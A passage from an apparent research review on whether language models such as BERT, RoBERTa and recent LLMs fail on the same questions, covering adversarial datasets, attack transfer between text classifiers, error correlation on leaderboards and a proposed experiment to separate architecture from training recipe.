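BiDAF's weakness is the most likely to come from architecture, because BiDAF barely learned from questions that BERT and RoBERTa learned from easily. But it is more than 100 times smaller than BERT-Large and had no language-model pretraining. To show that its architecture is responsible, researchers would have to give BiDAF similar pretraining or train a transformer of about the same size without pretraining.

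Other comparisons between recurrent networks and transformers have the same problem. Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, tested BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and two recurrent networks on altered MNLI examples. In one test, they added "and true is true" to the premise five times. The transformers lost about 2% or 3% of their accuracy, while the recurrent networks lost 29% and 35%.

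Recurrence alone doesn't explain this weakness, because Liu, Schwartz and Smith found that ESIM, which is also recurrent, lost only 2.5% on the same kind of test. On the test that adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, the three transformers all lost about a third of their accuracy despite their different training recipes. They may have learned the same misleading cue from MNLI.

Aspillaga and colleagues reported one striking difference between BERT and RoBERTa on that test. BERT's errors were mostly entailments that it labeled neutral, while RoBERTa's were mostly neutral examples that it labeled entailments. However, their numerical test shows a similar reversal between XLNet, which got 90% of the entailments right, and RoBERTa, which got 89% of the neutral examples right. Both differences would disappear if the analysis had accidentally swapped the two labels for RoBERTa, so they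 are weak evidence that the models fail in opposite ways.

### Which factors affect whether an attack transfers

*On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) came closer to a controlled comparison by changing one factor at a time. The researchers trained 63 models to classify news stories or film reviews. They then used an algorithm to replace words with synonyms until a model misclassified the text, and checked whether the other models misclassified it too.

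Some models are easier to fool than others, so the researchers needed a baseline for each one. They trained a second copy of each with a different random seed and measured how often text that fooled one copy also fooled the other. The table shows how far this rate fell below the baseline when the two models differed in one factor. A larger number means the factor made more difference.

| Difference between the models | News (points) | Film reviews (points) |
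|---|---|---|
| Tokenization: words, pieces of words or letters | 28.6 | 28.5 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 14.5 |
| Pretrained word vectors | 8.5 | 11.4 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 4.5 |

A second attack algorithm gave much smaller numbers but the same ranking. Architecture clearly mattered, and it mattered more than the choice of word vectors. But tokenization, which is part of the training recipe, mattered most. BERT's and RoBERTa's tokenizers both split words into pieces, so they differ much less than the word-based and letter-based tokenizers in this experiment.

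Transfer was also asymmetric. Text that fooled BERT-family models fooled recurrent LSTM networks 36% of the time, but text that fooled the LSTMs fooled BERT-family models only 19% of the time. Yuan and colleagues put BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT in one class, so these averages don't show how BERT and RoBERTa differ. Within that class, text made to fool models with less pretraining data was less effective against models with more.

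Every model shared some weaknesses. Yuan and colleagues derived word replacements that could fool all 63 models, such as changing "President" to "Chairman" in a news story about tax cuts. These replacements probably exploit patterns in the training data that every architecture learned.

Pretrained word vectors appear more important in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, by Li, Liu and colleagues. They searched for triggers, short strings of words that make a model misclassify almost any text they precede. Their networks were recurrent (LSTM), convolutional (CNN) or based on self-attention, the mechanism in transformers. Each used either no pretrained vectors or fixed ones from GloVe, FastText or BERT.

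Without pretrained vectors, the self-attention network was the hardest to fool. The best-known method for finding triggers succeeded on 43% of film reviews and 15% of Yelp reviews. Adding pretrained GloVe vectors to the same architecture removed this advantage, and the success rates rose to 100% and 97%.

Triggers also transferred best between networks with the same vectors. On film reviews, triggers made against an LSTM with BERT vectors worked on other architectures with BERT vectors at least as well as triggers made against those networks. On networks with GloVe or FastText vectors, they were at most 10% as effective. The networks with BERT vectors were hard to fool, which makes these ratios unreliable, but the same pattern appeared on Yelp reviews.

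These two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Yuan and colleagues compared simple word vectors with one another, while Li and colleagues found the largest difference between those vectors and BERT's. Li and colleagues also kept the vectors fixed during task training. Both studies used automatic attacks, which may not expose the same weaknesses as questions that people write.

### Newer designs pretrained on the same text

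*ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (Antoun, Sagot and Seddah, 2025) controls the pretraining text much better, comparing three transformer designs pretrained on the same 275 billion tokens of French. The oldest design is RoBERTa's. DeBERTaV3 handles the content and the position of each word separately, and ModernBERT has several changes that make it faster, including layers that relate each word only to nearby words. Antoun and colleagues also trained a second ModernBERT on a larger, more carefully filtered French dataset.

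The table gives averages over five fine-tuning seeds.

| Design | Question answering (F1) | Inference (accuracy) | Finding names (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 80.4 | 81.8 | 92.0 |
| ModernBERT | 81.3 | 83.3 | 92.0 |
| DeBERTaV3 | 83.0 | 84.8 | 93.4 |
| ModernBERT, filtered text | 81.1 | 83.7 | 91.8 |

On these tests, changing the model's design affected scores more than changing its training text. DeBERTaV3 beat ModernBERT by 1.4 to 1.7 points, while training ModernBERT on filtered text changed its scores by less than half a point. But both sets of text came mostly from the French web, so they differed less from each other than BERT's training text, which was books and Wikipedia, differs from RoBERTa's.

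The two models were also trained differently. DeBERTaV3 was trained to detect replaced words, as ELECTRA was, and ModernBERT to fill in blanks. Training went through the text once for DeBERTaV3 and about three times for ModernBERT. DeBERTaV3's lead could therefore come from its training task as well as its architecture.

Antoun and colleagues measured average scores but did not measure whether the models failed on the same examples. Since the models are public, other researchers could calculate error consistency on the French inference test without new pretraining.

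### An experiment that would separate the explanations

For example, researchers could separate the effects of architecture and recipe by training both BERT's network and ModernBERT's network with each of two recipes, BERT's and RoBERTa's. Each of the four combinations would need at least three pretraining runs, because researchers can't distinguish the recipe's effect from chance with a single run.

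One run of each combination would serve as an adversary, and the other runs would only be evaluated. Writers would all see the same passages and be randomly assigned to one of the four adversaries or to a group without a model, as in the experiment by Kaushik and colleagues. This would produce four adversarial datasets and one ordinary one.

The researchers would then average the scores according to what the tested model has in common with the adversary. These scores are invented:

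| Tested model | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| The adversary's pretrained model with a new fine-tuning seed | 16 |
| New pretraining run, same architecture and recipe | 20 |
| Same architecture, different recipe | 29 |
| Different architecture, same recipe | 22 |
| Different architecture and recipe | 31 |

In this example, a new pretraining run gains 4 points, which reflects errors specific to one pretrained model. Changing the recipe gains 9 points more than that run, and changing the architecture gains only 2 more, so the recipe would be responsible for most of the remaining difference. If architecture were the main cause, the 29 for the recipe change and the 22 for the architecture change would be roughly reversed.

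Each of the four combinations appears once as the adversary and once as the tested model in every row, so a strong model or a hard dataset would affect all the row averages equally. This comparison extends the double difference from two models to four and makes the same assumption, that a point of accuracy means the same at every level of difficulty.

Suppose each dataset has 1,000 independent questions and the models' results have a correlation of 0.5. Each row averages four datasets, so the choice of questions could shift the difference between two rows by about 1.3 points either way. The 9-point effect would be clear, and the 2-point effect would probably be detectable too. But variation between pretraining runs would add to the uncertainty. Sellam and colleagues' bootstrap can estimate this by resampling the runs of each combination separately.

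The pretraining is feasible for networks the size of BERT-Base. Antoun and colleagues needed 1,300 chip-hours on H100s to train ModernBERT on a trillion tokens, and gave a figure of 2,100 for the RoBERTa design. RoBERTa's recipe covers about two trillion tokens, so three runs of each network would take roughly 20,000 chip-hours, or less than three weeks on the 48 chips they used. BERT's recipe would add little to that. Including a network that isn't a transformer would take more compute but would test the effect of architecture more strongly.

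The 25 MultiBERTs allow a first step that takes less compute. Researchers could fine-tune them on SQuAD, test them on AdversarialQA, and recalculate RoBERTa's handicap on the RoBERTa set against each one. The handicap was 3.7 points in exact match against the original BERT. If it varied by several points from one BERT to another, much of it could be due to chance in BERT's pretraining. Measuring the same kind of chance in RoBERTa would require pretraining RoBERTa again.

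## Whether today's large language models fail on the same items

It is hard to tell from BERT and RoBERTa alone how unusual their differences are. Researchers can now compare hundreds of much larger models, because some public leaderboards publish every model's answer to every question. Nobody chose these questions to defeat a particular model, so the results aren't affected by the selection that complicates results on AdversarialQA and Adversarial NLI.

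### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compares models on two leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard covers open models, and most of its questions have ten options. Stanford's HELM leaderboard also includes proprietary models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and its questions have four options. The table shows how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong.

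| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Agreement expected from random choice | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs that agree more than random choice predicts | 100% | 97.5% |

Every pair of models chooses from the same options, including the tempting ones, so comparing pairs with each other is more informative than comparing them with random choice. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much more two models agree when they have something in common.

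| Extra agreement, in percentage points | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Same base architecture | 7.6 | not tested |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 | 13.6 |

The last row adds up the published effects of each model's accuracy and of their combination. Accuracy probably matters more on HELM because its models range from very weak to strong, whereas the researchers took their Hugging Face sample from that leaderboard's 500 most accurate models.

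More agreement among accurate models doesn't necessarily mean they share more blind spots. Suppose a question has one tempting wrong option and two absurd ones. If two weak models both err by guessing among all three, they will agree a third of the time. Stronger models rule out the absurd options, so when they err, they always agree on the tempting one. The researchers acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although accurate models may prefer those that are nearly right.

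Some pairs are so similar that they may not be separate models. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A leaderboard with many such pairs has less variety than the number of models on it suggests.

### Stronger models miss more of the same questions

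Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Similarity, measured with CAPA, rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. On MMLU-Pro, it rose in all 14 subjects.

Tempting wrong options could also raise CAPA, but Goel and colleagues found the same trend with error consistency, which does not depend on which wrong answer a model gives. Stronger models therefore also tend to miss the same questions more often than would be expected from their accuracies.

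Goel and colleagues tested whether strong models make similar mistakes because they have only the hardest questions left to miss. They grouped the questions by the share of models that answered them correctly. Average similarity was about the same at every level of difficulty, with a slight rise on the hardest questions. Mistakes in the answer key could have contributed to that rise.

The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow users' requests. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have used similar data for that training. If so, the models' similarity comes partly from how they were trained, and it could grow even among models whose pretraining differed.

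### What a shared architecture means on a leaderboard

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* uses "architecture" to mean the software class that runs a model, such as LlamaForCausalLM or Qwen2ForCausalLM. Many of the 349 models are versions of Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen that other people fine-tuned or merged, so two models with the same label often start from the same pretrained weights, like two fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa. The extra 7.6 points of agreement between models with the same label therefore reflect shared weights and training data as well as shared structure, and need not contradict the evidence that training recipes matter more than architecture.

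The label can also separate models that have the same structure. Hugging Face's software has different classes for BERT and RoBERTa, so by this definition they would count as different architectures.

Falcon3 and DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model make it possible to separate the effects of structure from those of training, because they carry the Llama label but were trained by other developers. If structure causes shared errors, these models should agree with Llama models more than with equally accurate models with other labels. The researchers have released their data, so this comparison would not require training new models.

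Goel and colleagues made a more direct comparison using Mamba, a design that reads text in order and keeps a running summary of it instead of using attention. They compared a Falcon model built on Mamba with a Falcon transformer, and both with two other transformers, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

| CAPA | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
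| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Among the base models, the Falcon transformer and Falcon Mamba are the most similar pair despite their different architectures, which suggests that how a model is trained matters. Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. But the Falcon transformer is more similar than Falcon Mamba to both non-Falcon transformers, before and after instruction tuning, as we would expect if architecture also had an effect.

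Accuracy could explain some of that difference, because more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the instruction-tuned Falcon transformer scored 41%, Llama 37% and Falcon Mamba 34%. With only one Mamba model in the comparison, the difference could also come from chance variation between training runs rather than from the design.

### Answering habits that look like shared ignorance

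Two models can fail the same questions because they share an answering habit, even if the gaps in their knowledge differ. Ali (2026) tested for this in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, using 24 models from ten families and 500 exam questions from the MMLU benchmark.

The test had to allow for the fact that all models tend to fail hard questions. Ali did this with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. If a model has skill θ and a question has difficulty b, the probability of a correct answer is

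P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>),

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When skill equals difficulty, P is 50%. With a = 1, it rises to 73% if skill is one unit higher than difficulty and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower. Ali also used versions that allow for lucky guesses.

If one overall skill explained all the results, models would not get any group of questions right or wrong together more often than this formula predicts. A blind spot shared by some of the models would create such a group. Ali looked for these groups in the correlations between questions, and the largest one depended on the letter of the correct answer. Some models tended to choose "A", so they did well on questions whose answer was "A", whatever the subject.

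To confirm this, Ali moved the answer options to different letters and tested the models again. The pattern followed the letters (correlations of 0.60 to 0.64) and hardly followed the questions (−0.06 to 0.16). Much of it came from Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that had answered "A" 81% of the time. When Ali removed that model, the largest pattern fell within the range a single skill could produce, but a smaller pattern remained.

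Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model got it right with the options in all four arrangements. A model that guesses has at most a 1 in 256 chance of doing that, whichever letters it picks most often. This left only a marginal pattern, which disappeared when Ali kept just one model from each group of closely related models, such as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Removing five other models at random didn't have this effect.

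Ali's results give little support to the idea that each family of models has its own large knowledge gaps, but they don't rule out small ones. In simulations, the method detected a second skill on science and technology questions more than 90% of the time when it was as strong as the main skill, but only about a fifth of the time when it was half as strong. Annotators who write questions against one model could find and exploit a much smaller gap than that.

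Letter preferences could also inflate the agreement rates on leaderboards by making two models choose the same wrong option. They are less likely to explain why agreement rises with accuracy, because Ali found the strongest preference in a weak model. Gemma-2-9B, a stronger model, did about equally well wherever the correct answer was placed.

A tendency to say "yes" has a similar effect. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked 15 open models whether claims such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" were true. On average, a pair of models both accepted 30.2% of the false claims. Raising the threshold for counting an answer as "yes", so that models accepted fewer claims overall, reduced the figure to 13.3%. More than half of the shared false acceptances therefore depended on how readily the models said yes.

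Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and that it is smaller, they share an error, whichever claim is true. With the stricter threshold, this check showed that at least 2% to 11% of what a typical pair of models agreed on was false, depending on which of three harder datasets the researchers used. Mistakes in an answer key can't explain those errors, as long as exactly one claim in each pair of opposites is true.

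### Whether models from different families make different errors

The share of items that two models both get wrong depends on how often each one errs and on how strongly their errors are correlated. If p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are their error rates and ρ is the correlation, Gorbett and colleagues write this share as

p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)).

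The first part is the overlap expected if the errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If both error rates are 20%, the independent part is 4% of all items. A correlation of 0.36 adds 5.8 percentage points, and a correlation of 0.26 adds 4.2.

Gorbett and colleagues calculated these average correlations for models of the same family and of different families using linear probes. These simple classifiers judge whether a claim is true from a model's internal activations instead of its answer. A mass-mean probe compares the activations with the averages for true and false claims, while a logistic probe is an ordinary linear classifier.

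| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False claims that both accept, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False claims that both accept, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation but hardly changed the number of shared errors, partly because the lower accuracy of some models in the mixed pairs offset the benefit. The correlations still fell, from 0.36 to 0.30 and from 0.42 to 0.38, when the two families with only one model each were left out. Among pairs of similarly sized models, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but few pairs remained, so a modest family effect is still possible.

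The probes may also share errors because the researchers fitted them to the same labelled examples, rather than because of anything in the models. Fitting them to separate examples lowered the correlation for logistic probes by 0.04 and left it about the same for mass-mean probes.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared actual answers on a more open-ended task. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts and planted five errors in each. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models then reviewed them in separate sessions. Song measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of planted errors that both found, divided by the number that at least one found.

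Two reviews by the same model overlapped by 52% to 62% on average. Claude's reviews overlapped by 46% with GPT-5.4's and by 37% with the smaller Gemini model's. Different models therefore found somewhat different errors, but even the same model found a noticeably different set on a second attempt. Comparing one review from each model would mix differences between models with variation between runs, as comparing one BERT run with one RoBERTa run does.

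In one pair of reviews, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They found 35 in common and both missed 65, which gives an error consistency of 0.31. Together they found 85 errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. Some of the mixed pair's advantage probably comes from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, since Claude's other two reviews found only 37 and 29. On the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, the mixed pair found 82 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

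These figures are less reliable than the leaderboard results. Song couldn't check the records of Claude's reviews against its original output. The software that matched reviews to planted errors may also have undercounted Claude's findings, because the errors were described in Korean and many of Claude's reviews were in English.

### Tests built from the failures of current models

Adversarial datasets are still in use, but their difficulty depends on the task format as well as the adversary. Goel and colleagues tested models on HellaSwag, which had been filtered against BERT, after converting each task into a yes-or-no decision. Models with up to 9 billion parameters often scored below 60%, where guessing gives 50%, so the researchers dropped the dataset. RoBERTa had scored 85% on the original task of choosing among four endings. New and old scores on a dataset can be compared only if the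 format is the same.

Researchers also continue to build new tests against a single model. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied questions where a prominent detail distracts from an obvious requirement. If someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, a model may recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there.

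The SaliTrap benchmark has 1,145 such requests. Software generated candidates and gave them to a strong reasoning model. If the model detected the problem too easily, another model rewrote the request to hide it better. Only requests that caused a failure entered the benchmark, so the benchmark puts that reasoning model, and probably closely related models, at a disadvantage.

All 12 models that Wu and colleagues tested did badly. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the trap most often, in 54.8% of cases, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. Eight of the 12 avoided it less than 30% of the time. Since the models came from eight developers, the weakness isn't limited to the model used to select the items.

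It is less clear that some groups of models share particular failures. Wu and colleagues measured the overlap between two models' failures the way Song measured the overlap between reviews. They found the most overlap among weaker open models and the least between Claude Opus 4.7 and the rest, which they took as evidence that weaker models converge on the same failures and that Claude's are more distinctive.

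But this measure rises automatically with the failure rate. MiniMax-M2.7 failed on about 91% of the traps and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on about 88%, so their expected overlap would be 81% even if their failures were independent. For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which failed on about 45% and 55%, the expected overlap is only 33%. Error consistency would show whether any similarity remains after accounting for these rates.

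Wu and colleagues also found that the models often had the knowledge they needed. They retested cases where four of the models had noticed the problem but helped with the impossible request anyway. When the researchers asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task, over 90% of these failures disappeared. That isn't very surprising, because the models had already noticed the problem. Better evidence comes from retesting two models on the whole benchmark with an instruction to check first whether the request was feasible. Both improved substantially without further training, so much of this weakness can't be inherent in the pretrained models.

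Other recent benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam, use several adversaries at once, which makes them less unfair to any one model.

Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 candidate questions and every model misses the same 70. Each model also has a 14% chance of missing each of the other 930, independently of the other models. Each model then misses about 200 questions, and the correlation between two models' errors is 0.30.

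| Questions kept | Number | Adversaries' score | Score of an equally good model that wasn't an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that one model missed | 200 | 0% | 56% |
| Those that three models all missed | 73 | 0% | 3% |

With three adversaries, the outside model's unfair advantage shrinks from 56 points to 3. But nearly all the remaining questions are ones that every model misses, so a test like this is better at finding shared weaknesses than weaknesses specific to one model.

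### How far the results apply to BERT and RoBERTa

The leaderboard studies found that even models from different developers usually share more errors than expected by chance. BERT and RoBERTa have more in common than many of those models do, so it is plausible to start by assuming that they share weaknesses.

But a high level of agreement on ordinary questions doesn't rule out a reversal on adversarial ones. Suppose model X was the adversary, and two other models have the same error rate p as X on the questions before selection. Using the formula from Gorbett and colleagues, the share of X's errors that another model repeats is

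p + ρ(1 − p),

where ρ is the correlation between that model's errors and X's. If p is 20%, a model with a correlation of 0.36 repeats 49% of X's errors and one with a correlation of 0.26 repeats 41%. All three models score 80% on ordinary questions. On the data built against X, one of the other models scores 51% and the other 59%.

A difference in correlation that barely affects the number of shared errors on ordinary data can therefore produce a gap of 8 points on adversarial data. To explain BERT's 1.5-point lead on the RoBERTa set, the retrained RoBERTa's correlation with the original adversary would have to be only about 0.02 higher than BERT's. If RoBERTa is the better model in general, the difference has to be larger to cancel out that advantage as well. Either way, BERT and RoBERTa could share most of their weaknesses and still produce the reversal, and ordinary benchmarks are unlikely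 to reveal such a small difference in similarity.

Some of the newer findings apply less well to models from 2018 and 2019. Developers often train large language models on similar web text and instruction data, while RoBERTa's pretraining text was about ten times the size of BERT's. More accurate models also tend to be more similar to each other, but this trend across many models doesn't predict how similar any particular pair will be.

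Chance differences between training runs are still a problem. When Goel and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1 to 9 billion parameters on one random half of the training data instead of the other, about 10% of the predictions changed. Their 15 tasks included the second round of Adversarial NLI. Two BERT-Base models fine-tuned with different seeds disagreed on about 8% of MNLI examples, so greater size doesn't seem to have removed this variation.

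None of these studies built one dataset against each of two current models and then tested both models on both datasets. That kind of comparison showed the reversal between BERT and RoBERTa, and similarity on ordinary questions can't replace it.
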